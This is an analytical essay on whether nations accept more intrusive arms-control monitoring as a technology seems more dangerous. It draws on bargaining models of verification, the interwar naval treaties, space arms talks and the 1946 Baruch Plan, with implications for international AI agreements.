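# How Much Intrusive Monitoring Nations Accept as a Technology Seems More Dangerous

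## What intrusive monitoring is, and the claim that danger makes it acceptable

Verification is the process by which states that have agreed to limit or ban a weapon judge whether the others are keeping the agreement. Monitoring is the part of verification that collects the information, using satellites, cameras or inspectors on the ground. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the two words this way. Monitoring is more intrusive the more access it gives to places, records and people that a state would otherwise keep off limits. Governments have quarrelled over how much intrusion to allow since 1946, when the first plans for controlling atomic energy appeared. Several recent writers on artificial intelligence expect governments to allow more as AI comes to look more dangerous.

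Nations have accepted intrusive monitoring for some dangerous weapons but not for others. For thirteen years some thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Biological weapons, by contrast, have no inspectorate. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them and nearly every state has joined it, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as essentially a gentleman's agreement. In August 2026 diplomats in Geneva were still settling the wording of what a discussion of verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Their working group has one session left, which UNODA, the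 UN's disarmament office, lists for 7–11 December 2026. CBW Events reports that the members do agree that a conference in 2027 should set up another working group.

A disease that spreads across borders is about as frightening as a medium-range missile. Does greater perceived danger lead states to accept more intrusive monitoring, or does something else determine how much they accept?

### Seven forms of monitoring

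SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, once arranged seven forms of monitoring on a scale from remote sensing to unlimited on-site inspection, "the most intrusive form of monitoring". Each lets an outsider learn something besides whether the state is complying.

1. National technical means are whatever a state can observe by itself from outside, with satellites, radar or seismographs. Under the early US–Soviet arms limits the two sides relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to count each other's weapons, as Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A satellite over a missile field also photographs the airfield next door. But the other side would have looked anyway: the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), written for the US Congress, took it as certain that America would go on watching Soviet weapons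 whether or not a treaty restricted them. What the watched state gives up is the freedom to hide things or to interfere with the satellites.

2. Declarations are a state's reports about itself. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons must declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. The United States and the Soviet Union went further and told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, a list that an enemy could also use for targeting.

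3. Remote sensors and seals stay on the site when the inspectors have gone home. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, keeps cameras and seals at them. Footage that shows nobody removing fuel also shows when the plant runs and how often it stops.

4. Routine visits take inspectors to sites that the state has declared. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, American officials went to Russian nuclear bases every few weeks, looked into silos, counted warheads and measured rockets with tape measures, according to Federal News Network's *START expiration ends U.S. inspection of Russian nuclear bases* (2010). A visitor with eyes also notices the guards, the roads and the state of the equipment.

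5. Portal monitoring puts inspectors permanently at a factory's exits, as at Votkinsk. They could measure every vehicle that came out and look inside any that was large enough to hold a missile of the listed type, as DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a US defence agency's fact sheet, explains. The plant also built missiles that the treaties allowed, so the monitors could keep a running count of Russia's lawful production.

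6. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party demands because it suspects another of a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, such an inspection can begin within twelve hours of notification and the accused state cannot refuse it, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The accuser picks the site, and might pick it for what else is there. Rules on managed access exist for this reason: they let the host shield unrelated secrets, provided it answers the compliance question some other way.

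7. Anytime, anywhere inspection is a right to enter any site at short notice with no right of refusal. In principle a codebreaking centre or a president's office is then as open as a missile store. States have mostly met this form as a demand. The nearest thing to it in practice was Iraq after 1991, and Iraq had just lost a war.

The order is rough because forms of monitoring differ in both how much they expose and how long they last. The inspectors at Votkinsk watched one set of gates day and night for years, while a challenge inspection might open much of a plant for a few days or might never take place. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements on the strength of their verification and marks depth of access separately from number of mechanisms, which seems right. Countries also use several forms together. The United States and Russia have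 collected most of what they need with their own national technical means and used inspections to confirm what each side reported, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

### Demanding, accepting and carrying out

People who write about "willingness to be monitored" often conflate the monitoring a state demands of others, what it accepts on its own soil, and what inspectors carry out. All three differed in the case of the 1963 nuclear test ban. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Washington was asking for seven on-site inspections a year, while Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, so no inspections took place under it.

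Fear most directly affects how much a state demands to see of others. UNIDIR observes that the certainty of detection a verification system aims for depends on how dangerous cheating would be. A frightened state will not necessarily show more of itself, but the two are linked because each party wants as much intrusion as possible into the others' affairs and can usually get it only by accepting the same. Sometimes people realize late that they would have to accept inspections too. In 1989 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment how many "anytime, anywhere" inspections the United States might need to find hidden Soviet missiles or factories. It came up only later, in consultations with the office's congressional board, that Soviet inspectors would then be visiting American facilities and that somebody should study what this would cost.

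Agreeing to inspections in a treaty is also different from undergoing them. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia accepted inspections under New START, the 2011 successor to START, but refused to resume them after a pause for the Covid pandemic and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has accepted challenge inspections, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states have tended not to request them when a great power supports the suspected violator. A treaty's text is therefore good evidence of what governments were willing to sign, but much weaker evidence of how much inspection they would tolerate in practice.

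### Danger to everyone and danger from a rival

"Danger" can also be divided into two kinds, shared hazards and rival advantages. A shared hazard threatens every state, whoever builds the technology. An engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, for example, will infect the citizens of the country that made it along with everyone else's. A rival advantage is dangerous because an adversary may have the technology first or have more of it. The same virus would be a rival advantage if an adversary kept it safely contained and had a vaccine.

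Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts both dangers into a single model of two countries developing AI. The shared hazard is a catastrophic failure or loss of control, with some chance of happening each month. In Gan's scenario, eighteen months of full-speed development has a 75% probability of ending that way. The rival advantage is measured in time. The second country starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Both countries gain from pausing together because it makes catastrophe less likely, but each is tempted to keep developing AI in secret. An agreement can hold when the burden of the monitoring needed to deter this is no greater than either country's gain from cooperating.

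The two dangers affect different sides of that condition. The greater the catastrophe that a pause averts, the more each country gains from the pause and the more monitoring it will accept. Deterring a stronger rival takes more monitoring. If the second country had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring a secret advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. However, Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out what inspectors might learn and take home, which is often the larger worry with intrusive monitoring. Access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

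Competition for an advantage can also divide the two parties. Daley argues that if a large enough lead in AI would be lasting and decisive, the country behind may welcome monitoring while the leader has no incentive to take part. Both governments could then think the technology extremely dangerous and still have good reasons to disagree about inspectors.

### The claim in print

Wasil and colleagues, who studied five international security arrangements for lessons about AI, state the claim most plainly. They expect that the transparency nations allow "will likely be proportional to the perceived risks". This is hard to apply literally because neither transparency nor perceived risk has a unit. Elsewhere they say only that nations may be more or less willing to tolerate invasive monitoring depending on the danger they perceive. Their case studies cover each agreement's purpose, powers, governance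 and violations, but do not measure how much danger nations perceived. In the example that accompanies the prediction, the United States rejected a verification proposal for biological weapons out of concern for proprietary information, so something other than danger decided the outcome.

Baker makes a more modest version of the argument, that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than they were for nuclear weapons because AI security has been a low priority, and that the difference may shrink as the risks become more pressing. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that leaders in the 1960s believed nuclear war could end mankind, and that the signatories of the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore accepted IAEA inspections they might otherwise have thought too expensive or too great an infringement of sovereignty. Finke cites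 President Kennedy as evidence of this belief, but the treaty required inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, so the United States did not have to accept them. Finke also ranks preserving sovereignty above verifiability in the AI agreement the paper recommends, even after assuming that governments will fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war.

The boldest version appeared on 5 August 2026 in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's AI companies with read-only access to their records. The article concludes that this requires no new technology, "only shared risks serious enough to demand" a slowdown. On this view, danger is almost enough to make intrusive monitoring acceptable. The article stresses hazards it calls symmetric,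 such as mass unemployment, terrorism and rogue AI agents, and treats fear of a rival's military dominance as one more reason to agree. Gan's model and Daley's argument both suggest that this fear can just as well be a reason to refuse.

Unusually, Wan and colleagues asked whether the relationship exists. They found that treaties on high-risk weapons have stronger verification on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but with many exceptions, which they attribute to the politics of the negotiations.

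### What would count as evidence

The contrast between Votkinsk and the biological weapons ban is limited evidence against the claim, because missiles and germs differ in more than how much people fear them. Daley, drawing on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, points out that missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, governments resist outsiders in their biological laboratories partly because weapons work there is often indistinguishable from legitimate research and partly because the laboratories hold proprietary technology. An inspector in a vaccine plant may therefore learn a lot about the company but little about weapons. A fairer test would follow one government and one technology over time.

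The claim would gain support if a government grew more afraid of a technology and then let inspectors into its own sites that had been closed to them. The evidence of fear must be independent of the inspections, such as intelligence estimates or records of private deliberations. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the fear is inferred from the access it is supposed to explain. Other changes at the time also matter. A lost war, sanctions, a new leader with his own reasons for openness, or an instrument that reveals less unrelated information to inspectors could each lead a government to grant access without any rise in fear.

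A government that grew more alarmed about a technology without offering to accept more monitoring would be evidence against the claim. So would negotiators who dropped the feared activity from a treaty to avoid the inspections it would need, or states that allowed more access as their fear fell. An increase in the monitoring that states demand of each other is weak evidence either way.

Failed negotiations matter as much as treaties in testing this claim. A dataset of signed agreements, like the 31 that Wan and colleagues scored, leaves out cases in which governments were afraid but still refused monitoring, so it may overstate how far danger persuaded governments to accept it. The AI Frontiers version of the claim is also hard to test, because its defenders can explain any refusal by saying that the shared risks were not yet serious enough. Unless they specify beforehand how serious the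 risks must be, no refusal could count as evidence against it.

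## A bargaining model of danger and monitoring

Gan's model counts only the cost of monitoring. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat it as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race and examine what happens when the inspectors' findings would help in a war.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Two rivals could in principle agree on whatever division of territory and influence an arms race would produce, and save the money they would have spent on arms. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat, but a state can always dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect it. The model starts from the puzzle of why states so seldom do this.

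### The players and their payoffs

Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide. B may try to arm, and A watches. In each period A either offers a division or takes a costly action against B, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or a military build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and then accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to spend on arms. The game ends in conflict if B refuses an offer or A takes its costly action.

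The model needs these quantities:

- δ (delta) is how much a payoff next period counts compared with the same payoff now. It is less than 1.
- k is what one period's attempt to arm costs B.
- λ (lambda) is the probability that the attempt succeeds within the period. Success becomes public at once.
- τ (tau) is the probability that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded. It is lower when A has only its own spies and satellites, and higher when B is open.
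- W_n is what B can expect from conflict once it is newly armed.
- V_p is what B gets if A catches it and punishes it.
- G is B's gain from successful cheating, W_n − V_p.
- S is the surplus from a deal. The whole future is worth 1/(1−δ) to the two states together, and S is what remains after subtracting what they would get between them if the deal collapsed.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. A can work out that B is arming, so B has no need to conceal it. B still stays closed because openness would help A in a fight, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix.

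### How much detection a deal needs

Suppose the deal is worth D to B from next period on. If B complies, it can look forward to δD. If it cheats, it pays k now and succeeds with probability λ. When the attempt fails, A either catches B, which then gets V_p, or misses it, and B goes on enjoying D. B therefore complies if

δD ≥ −k + δ{λW_n + (1−λ)[τV_p + (1−τ)D]}.

A can reward compliance with better offers, but only until D reaches V_p + S. Beyond that A would do better without the deal. Putting V_p + S in place of D and collecting terms gives what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement:

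δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. On the left is the reward B would lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out. Solving for τ gives the least detection that will deter B:

τ ≥ [(δλG − k)/(δS) − λ] / (1−λ).

As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and k = 0.05, so that the whole future is worth 10. If S is 2 and G is 4, A needs about a 0.08 probability of detecting an attempt in each period. If G doubles to 8, A needs about 0.30. If S then doubles to 4, about 0.10 is enough. A therefore needs a higher probability of detection when B's new arms would be worth more, and a lower one when both sides would lose more if the deal collapsed.

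Moving S and G separately is a simplification, because V_p enters into both and B's prospects without a deal can improve as W_n rises. S also depends on what would happen without a deal. If A would tolerate B's arming rather than fight, a deal saves only the cost of the arms, about 0.26 with these numbers, so a surplus of 2 or 4 assumes that the alternative is conflict. The example shows the direction in which the inequality tends to shift, but it does not solve the whole game.

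Coe and Vaynman conclude that a country with advanced nuclear skills needs closer monitoring than a beginner, because its λ is higher. They also conclude that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody is supposed to have any.

Their most surprising result is that if monitoring reveals nothing of military use, the two states can always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. In the example with S at 2, even a gain of 10, the whole value in dispute, would require a τ of only about 0.41, and B can always admit enough inspectors to reach that. If B cheated under perfect monitoring, B would arm just as fast and A would respond just as slowly as they would without a deal, so A risks nothing by trying one. The result depends on periods short enough that B cannot get far before A reacts, so it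 would not cover a weapon that B could finish within a single period.

### How much openness is safe

In practice inspectors do learn things of military use. If they learn enough, A may prefer to break the deal and exploit what it knows. B can also break the deal openly, by expelling the inspectors and then arming. A deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get in these ways, and the two amounts may add up to more than there is to share. Rearranged, the second condition in Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3 is

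W_o(τ) ≤ 1/(1−δ) + k/δ − λW_n − (1−λ)V_c.

W_o(τ) is what A could expect from conflict with a B that is open enough to give detection τ, and V_c is what B can expect without a deal. W_o rises as B opens further, and the τ at which it reaches the limit on the right is the most openness B can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call the condition the security requirement.

The limit on W_o also falls as W_n rises. When B has more to gain from arming, expelling the inspectors becomes more attractive, so A must offer B more to keep it in the deal. A then keeps less for itself, and a smaller military windfall from the inspections is enough to tempt it into attacking. With the numbers above, raising W_n by one unit lowers the limit by 0.1. If V_c also rises, because B's prospects without a deal depend on its chance of arming, the limit falls by about 0.53.

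A deal therefore needs at least as much openness as A requires, but no more than B can safely allow. Where inspections reveal military secrets quickly, there may be no such level. Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to two states that both arm and both inspect. In that version, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

How much an inspection exposes depends on the weapon and on the country. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on building it into weapons. Producing the material is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Building the weapons is a small, quick job that a state could do on any of many military bases under cover of ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit those bases. The same inspection also reveals more in a secretive country than in one where newspapers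 already report on the army and private companies own the plants.

Officials reasoned this way long before anyone wrote down the model. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA advised in 1951 that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. To protect those secrets, the agency recommended limits on inspection, although it thought unrestricted inspection was the only way to be sure of Soviet disclosure.

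### Two kinds of danger in one model

Coe and Vaynman do not distinguish a rival's advantage from a hazard to everyone. What follows is an inference from their inequalities, not one of their results.

A large W_n represents a rival advantage. It raises the monitoring A needs, as a stronger rival did in Gan's model, but also lowers the monitoring B can safely allow, so the range of possible deals shrinks from both ends. Growing fear of a rival advantage should make governments demand more inspection and find it harder to agree on any inspection.

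A shared hazard can instead reduce the detection a deal needs. Suppose that without a deal each state faces a risk of disaster that lowers its payoff by one unit, and that B bears this loss whether or not its arming succeeds. S then rises by two and G stays the same, as in the example, where raising the surplus from 2 to 4 cut the necessary detection from 0.30 to 0.10. The limit on safe openness also rises by one unit, because both W_n and V_c have fallen. If successful arming would protect B from the disaster, G rises too, but the necessary detection still falls. In that case, a hazard that lowered only B's payoff by one unit would reduce the necessary detection from 0.30 to about 0.20.

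All this holds only if the deal removes the hazard and nothing else would. If A could end the danger by bombing B's laboratories, A's alternative to a deal would be no worse than before. If a third country could cause the same disaster, a deal between A and B would reduce the danger less. Both governments must also believe the hazard is real. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* suggests that this belief fades, because the longer several states hold nuclear weapons without using them, the harder it is to generate the concern that moved Cold War negotiators.

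Greater danger therefore has no fixed effect on monitoring in this model. A technology may well be dangerous in both ways, and then the outcome depends on which danger grows faster.

### Warships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers agreed to limit their battleships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 restricted the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships, but neither provided for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long "from one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought it could spot a large one without inspection, which in the model means that A's unaided τ was already high enough.

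Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. A country with conscription could turn civilians into soldiers within weeks, and a factory that made airliners could make bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, as Allied inspectors had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Coe and Vaynman find that the British and French governments both thought this supervision had worked. France wanted inspections in any agreement on land or air forces.

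Britain did not want inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that stocks of some war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and ministers worried in 1933 that inspectors would show the French how little this promise was worth. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly worried that Japan might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

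The American worry fits the model closely, because the inspecting rival would be the one to exploit what it learned. The British worry fits less well, because Britain was afraid of losing an ally's confidence, which a game between two states does not represent. The British worry does support the broader point that a government may refuse inspectors when it has broken no rule and is hiding only weakness.

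Britain's refusal did not last either. Britain sent the German, French and Italian governments a memorandum on disarmament, which Hansard (1934) dates to 29 January of that year. The newspaper report *BRITAIN'S PROPOSALS* describes Geneva as welcoming Britain's acceptance of "permanent and automatic control". Hitler had been in power for a year by then, so the timing fits the idea that danger makes inspection more acceptable. But Germany had already left the disarmament conference, no convention followed, and Britain never had to admit inspectors.

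Some historians have suggested instead that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in conference transcripts or in internal British and American discussions. Delegates did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

### Which technologies are hard to inspect

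Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), break the trade-off down into two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the two versions look like, whether they are developed separately, where and how states deploy them, and how fast one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low. Each visit also exposes more if the technology is highly integrated, because the inspected item sits beside other equipment or shares its parts.

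| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Limits that rely on outside observation or restricted visits (warships, aircraft, tanks) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspection of a narrow set of activities (nuclear fuel production) | A "dead zone" where agreements usually fail (cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970) |

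Space technology is the most useful case because it moved from the best of these groups to the worst while the two main rivals stayed the same. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an armed one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear and other strategic weapons in orbit but included no provisions for verification.

In the 1970s spacecraft became able to dock with satellites, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Soviet officials feared that the American Space Shuttle might attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. American officials feared sabotage under cover of peaceful docking. Both governments saw that a race to build anti-satellite weapons could make war more likely, and they negotiated in 1978–79, in 1981–82 and again in the late 1980s. Despite strong fears on both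 sides, every attempt failed and no inspections followed. By then the armed forces of both countries depended on satellites, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures needed for verification could create "an unacceptable risk". Relations between the superpowers also worsened during part of this period, which may help explain the failures, but the first talks had stalled over the Shuttle and similar questions before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended détente.

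Vaynman and Volpe apply the scheme to 24 technologies, splitting some into periods to get 29 cases. They rate 23 as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. The coverage is impressive, but no case counts against them, which suggests that the tests are easy to pass. In the two mixed groups they predict "modest" prospects, and a failed negotiation can fit that about as well as a treaty. They also count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, though it is hard to know whether governments ever much wanted one. Finally, they hold political factors constant by assumption, so the ratings cannot show how much technology matters compared with those factors.

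They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because the difference between a civilian and a military system may lie deep in its code and much of the economy will use the same methods. They suggest regulating how states use such technology rather than whether they possess it, but admit that other states could then respond only after the harm is done.

### Rivals who are unsure of each other

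In Coe and Vaynman's game, everything is common knowledge except B's secret spending on arms, so A knows how tempted B is to cheat. Vaynman drops this assumption in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and argues that such agreements become more likely when one side grows less sure of the other's incentives.

Vaynman considers a state most uncertain when it thinks its rival is equally likely to have strong or weak incentives to violate a deal. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat, or 90% sure it would not, is not uncertain in this sense. In her account, domestic upheaval in the rival country, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make a government that was confident either way less sure.

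The effect of new uncertainty depends on how much the states trusted each other before. States that trusted each other may have had an informal understanding without monitoring. When they become less sure of each other, they hedge with a formal agreement and light exchanges of information. States that expected to be deceived would have had no agreement. When they become less sure of this, cooperation becomes worth a risk, but only with intensive monitoring. Vaynman's cases include the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles and, according to the book's index, the Egyptian–Israeli peace treaty of 1979 and the Lahore Declaration of 1999.

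In this model, states accept no monitoring when each is confident in the other, the most when former enemies become unsure of each other, and none when both are certain of betrayal. A government that grew steadily more afraid of its rival could therefore welcome inspectors for a time and later refuse them.

### How far to trust the model

In Coe and Vaynman's basic version, B is either open or closed, but real negotiators argue over how many visits to allow, how much notice inspectors must give and which rooms they may enter. This simplification matters less than it seems to, because they show that under some conditions no degree of openness would support a deal. A more serious limitation is that they treat the relation between detection and exposure as fixed, although negotiators can change it. In the talks on medium-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that could recognise a banned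 missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. A neutral inspectorate might do the same, if both sides trusted it to report violations and keep everything else secret.

The model also assumes that states judge their own risks correctly and understand each other's, but American officials largely failed to see that Saddam Hussein was obstructing inspectors partly to protect his own life. A state's offers can also misrepresent the risks it sees. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

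It also matters whose security is at stake. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Soviet leaders guarded their military sites partly because they feared openness would make their own citizens doubt the system. The leadership's view of how much secrecy it needed changed in the mid-1980s. The model can represent such fears as a lower payoff for B when it is open, but the cost of inspection then depends on who governs and what they believe, as well as on weapons and geography.

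Other scholars, including Nancy Gallagher, consider domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves disagree mainly about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter, so if inspection revealed no secrets, a government could accept as much of it as its most suspicious hawks wanted. This reply is persuasive about hawks who would support a treaty once they felt sure of catching violations. It does not address officials who want no treaty at all, since they can answer every concession on inspection by asking for more. The two groups are hard to tell apart from the record because both say that the monitoring is inadequate.

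## International control of atomic energy, 1946

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs and put its atomic plants under an international authority, once a system of control over every country was working. Fear of the bomb led officials to propose this very intrusive system. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that nobody in the 1940s made comparable proposals for any other weapon. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb but was secretly building one, did not agree to the offer.

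### How dangerous the bomb looked

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada described atomic weapons as "means of destruction hitherto unknown". They added that there was no adequate military defence against them and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, shocked a public hearing that autumn by saying that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties.

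People who recognized the bomb's power disagreed about whom it threatened. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought it endangered every country, and in 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach Moscow before an arms race began. Groves saw it as an advantage over rivals, which for the moment only the United States had. He argued to Congress in January 1946 that if there were to be atomic weapons, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

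Stalin wanted to stop Washington from turning its atomic monopoly into political gains, David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He does not appear to have feared the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, according to the historians on whom Zaidi and Dafoe rely. So Stalin, too, was most concerned about a rival's advantage.

Greater fear of the atomic bomb led Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, to ask for less monitoring. In December 1944 he wanted concessions, such as a more liberal Soviet system, in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he was more worried about the bomb and had given up on concessions, and he proposed a simple covenant with Moscow that included no safeguards. He was also about to retire, which may have made a bold proposal easier.

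### Why the first American plan rejected inspection alone

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. Their *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

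The consultants set out to design an inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs involve mostly the same steps. If governments could take those steps on a promise to stop short of a bomb, inspectors would have to watch everything from the mine onwards. They would also need to know as much as the people they were watching, since they could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. The consultants doubted that scientists of that quality would want to spend their careers policing others.

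A single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues expected this monitoring to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". They also thought suspicion would reinforce itself, because a government that believed its neighbour was cheating would have a strong reason to cheat as well.

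The consultants' alternative was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run the mines, refineries and plants that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still do research and operate power stations under licence. A government running its own enrichment plant would be in breach whatever it said the plant was for, so inspectors would not have to judge its intentions. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the consultants made military and civilian work distinguishable by deciding who was allowed to do each. They also wanted the Authority's plants spread among countries, so that a state seizing those on its territory would give the others warning and leave them with plants on their own territory.

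This would have reduced policing but arguably not intrusion, because foreign managers would have replaced foreign inspectors and the Authority would have needed to locate every country's uranium.

The plan also relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing another isotope into reactor fuel. The consultants believed this could make the fuel useless for weapons unless someone undertook a large and difficult effort to reverse the process, so governments could hold it safely. Other scientists, and Groves, soon criticised the idea as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that later history has not supported it.

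The consultants proposed a timetable that protected American interests. The Authority would begin with raw materials, and the United States would give up its plants and bombs over a period of years. If the plan collapsed midway, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson's committee added in its covering letter that the plan did not require America to stop making bombs when the Authority began work. Bush, Conant and Groves all signed the letter. They disagreed widely about how long the American monopoly would last, but they could all support a plan that preserved it for the time being.

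### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told its twelve members that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) keeps the Authority but adds "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The Carnegie Endowment notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

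Baruch also insisted that no great power be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He argued that the response to a violation had to be fast, because once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Acheson and the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, by war if necessary. They seem to have been right, but Baruch had told the American public that the point was vital, which made it hard for him to give up.

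The order of steps mattered more. America would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only when control was working and the penalties were in place. But one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The survey formally applied to every country, but Wallace saw that it would weaken Moscow's bargaining position far more, since the Soviet Union's only two advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its ore. The American advantages were bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and overseas bases, and a geological survey would take none of them away. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the arrangement as a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what it wanted to know and then abandon the process.

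### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union on 19 June with a draft treaty, listed in the UN's catalogue as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. One committee under the Council would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would ensure that states kept the agreement. In July, according to the press report *Soviet's Proposal* in Papers Past, Gromyko argued that producing atomic weapons was incompatible with using atomic energy only for peace.

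| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Acheson–Lilienthal** | Some theoretical knowledge and its uranium sources early; plants and bombs later, with no date fixed | Its uranium sources early; any plants later |
| **Baruch** | Its uranium sources early; bombs and know-how only once control and penalties were working | Its uranium sources early; its bomb programme, and its veto over punishment |
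| **Gromyko** | All its bombs within three months | Its right to build a bomb, enforced by its own courts |

The United States and the Soviet Union each asked the other to take the larger risk first. According to the Energy Department's history in OSTI's *International Control*, the United States was sending its wartime army home while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe, and it refused to give up its deterrent without controls it considered adequate. Historians doubt that Moscow expected Gromyko's terms to succeed.

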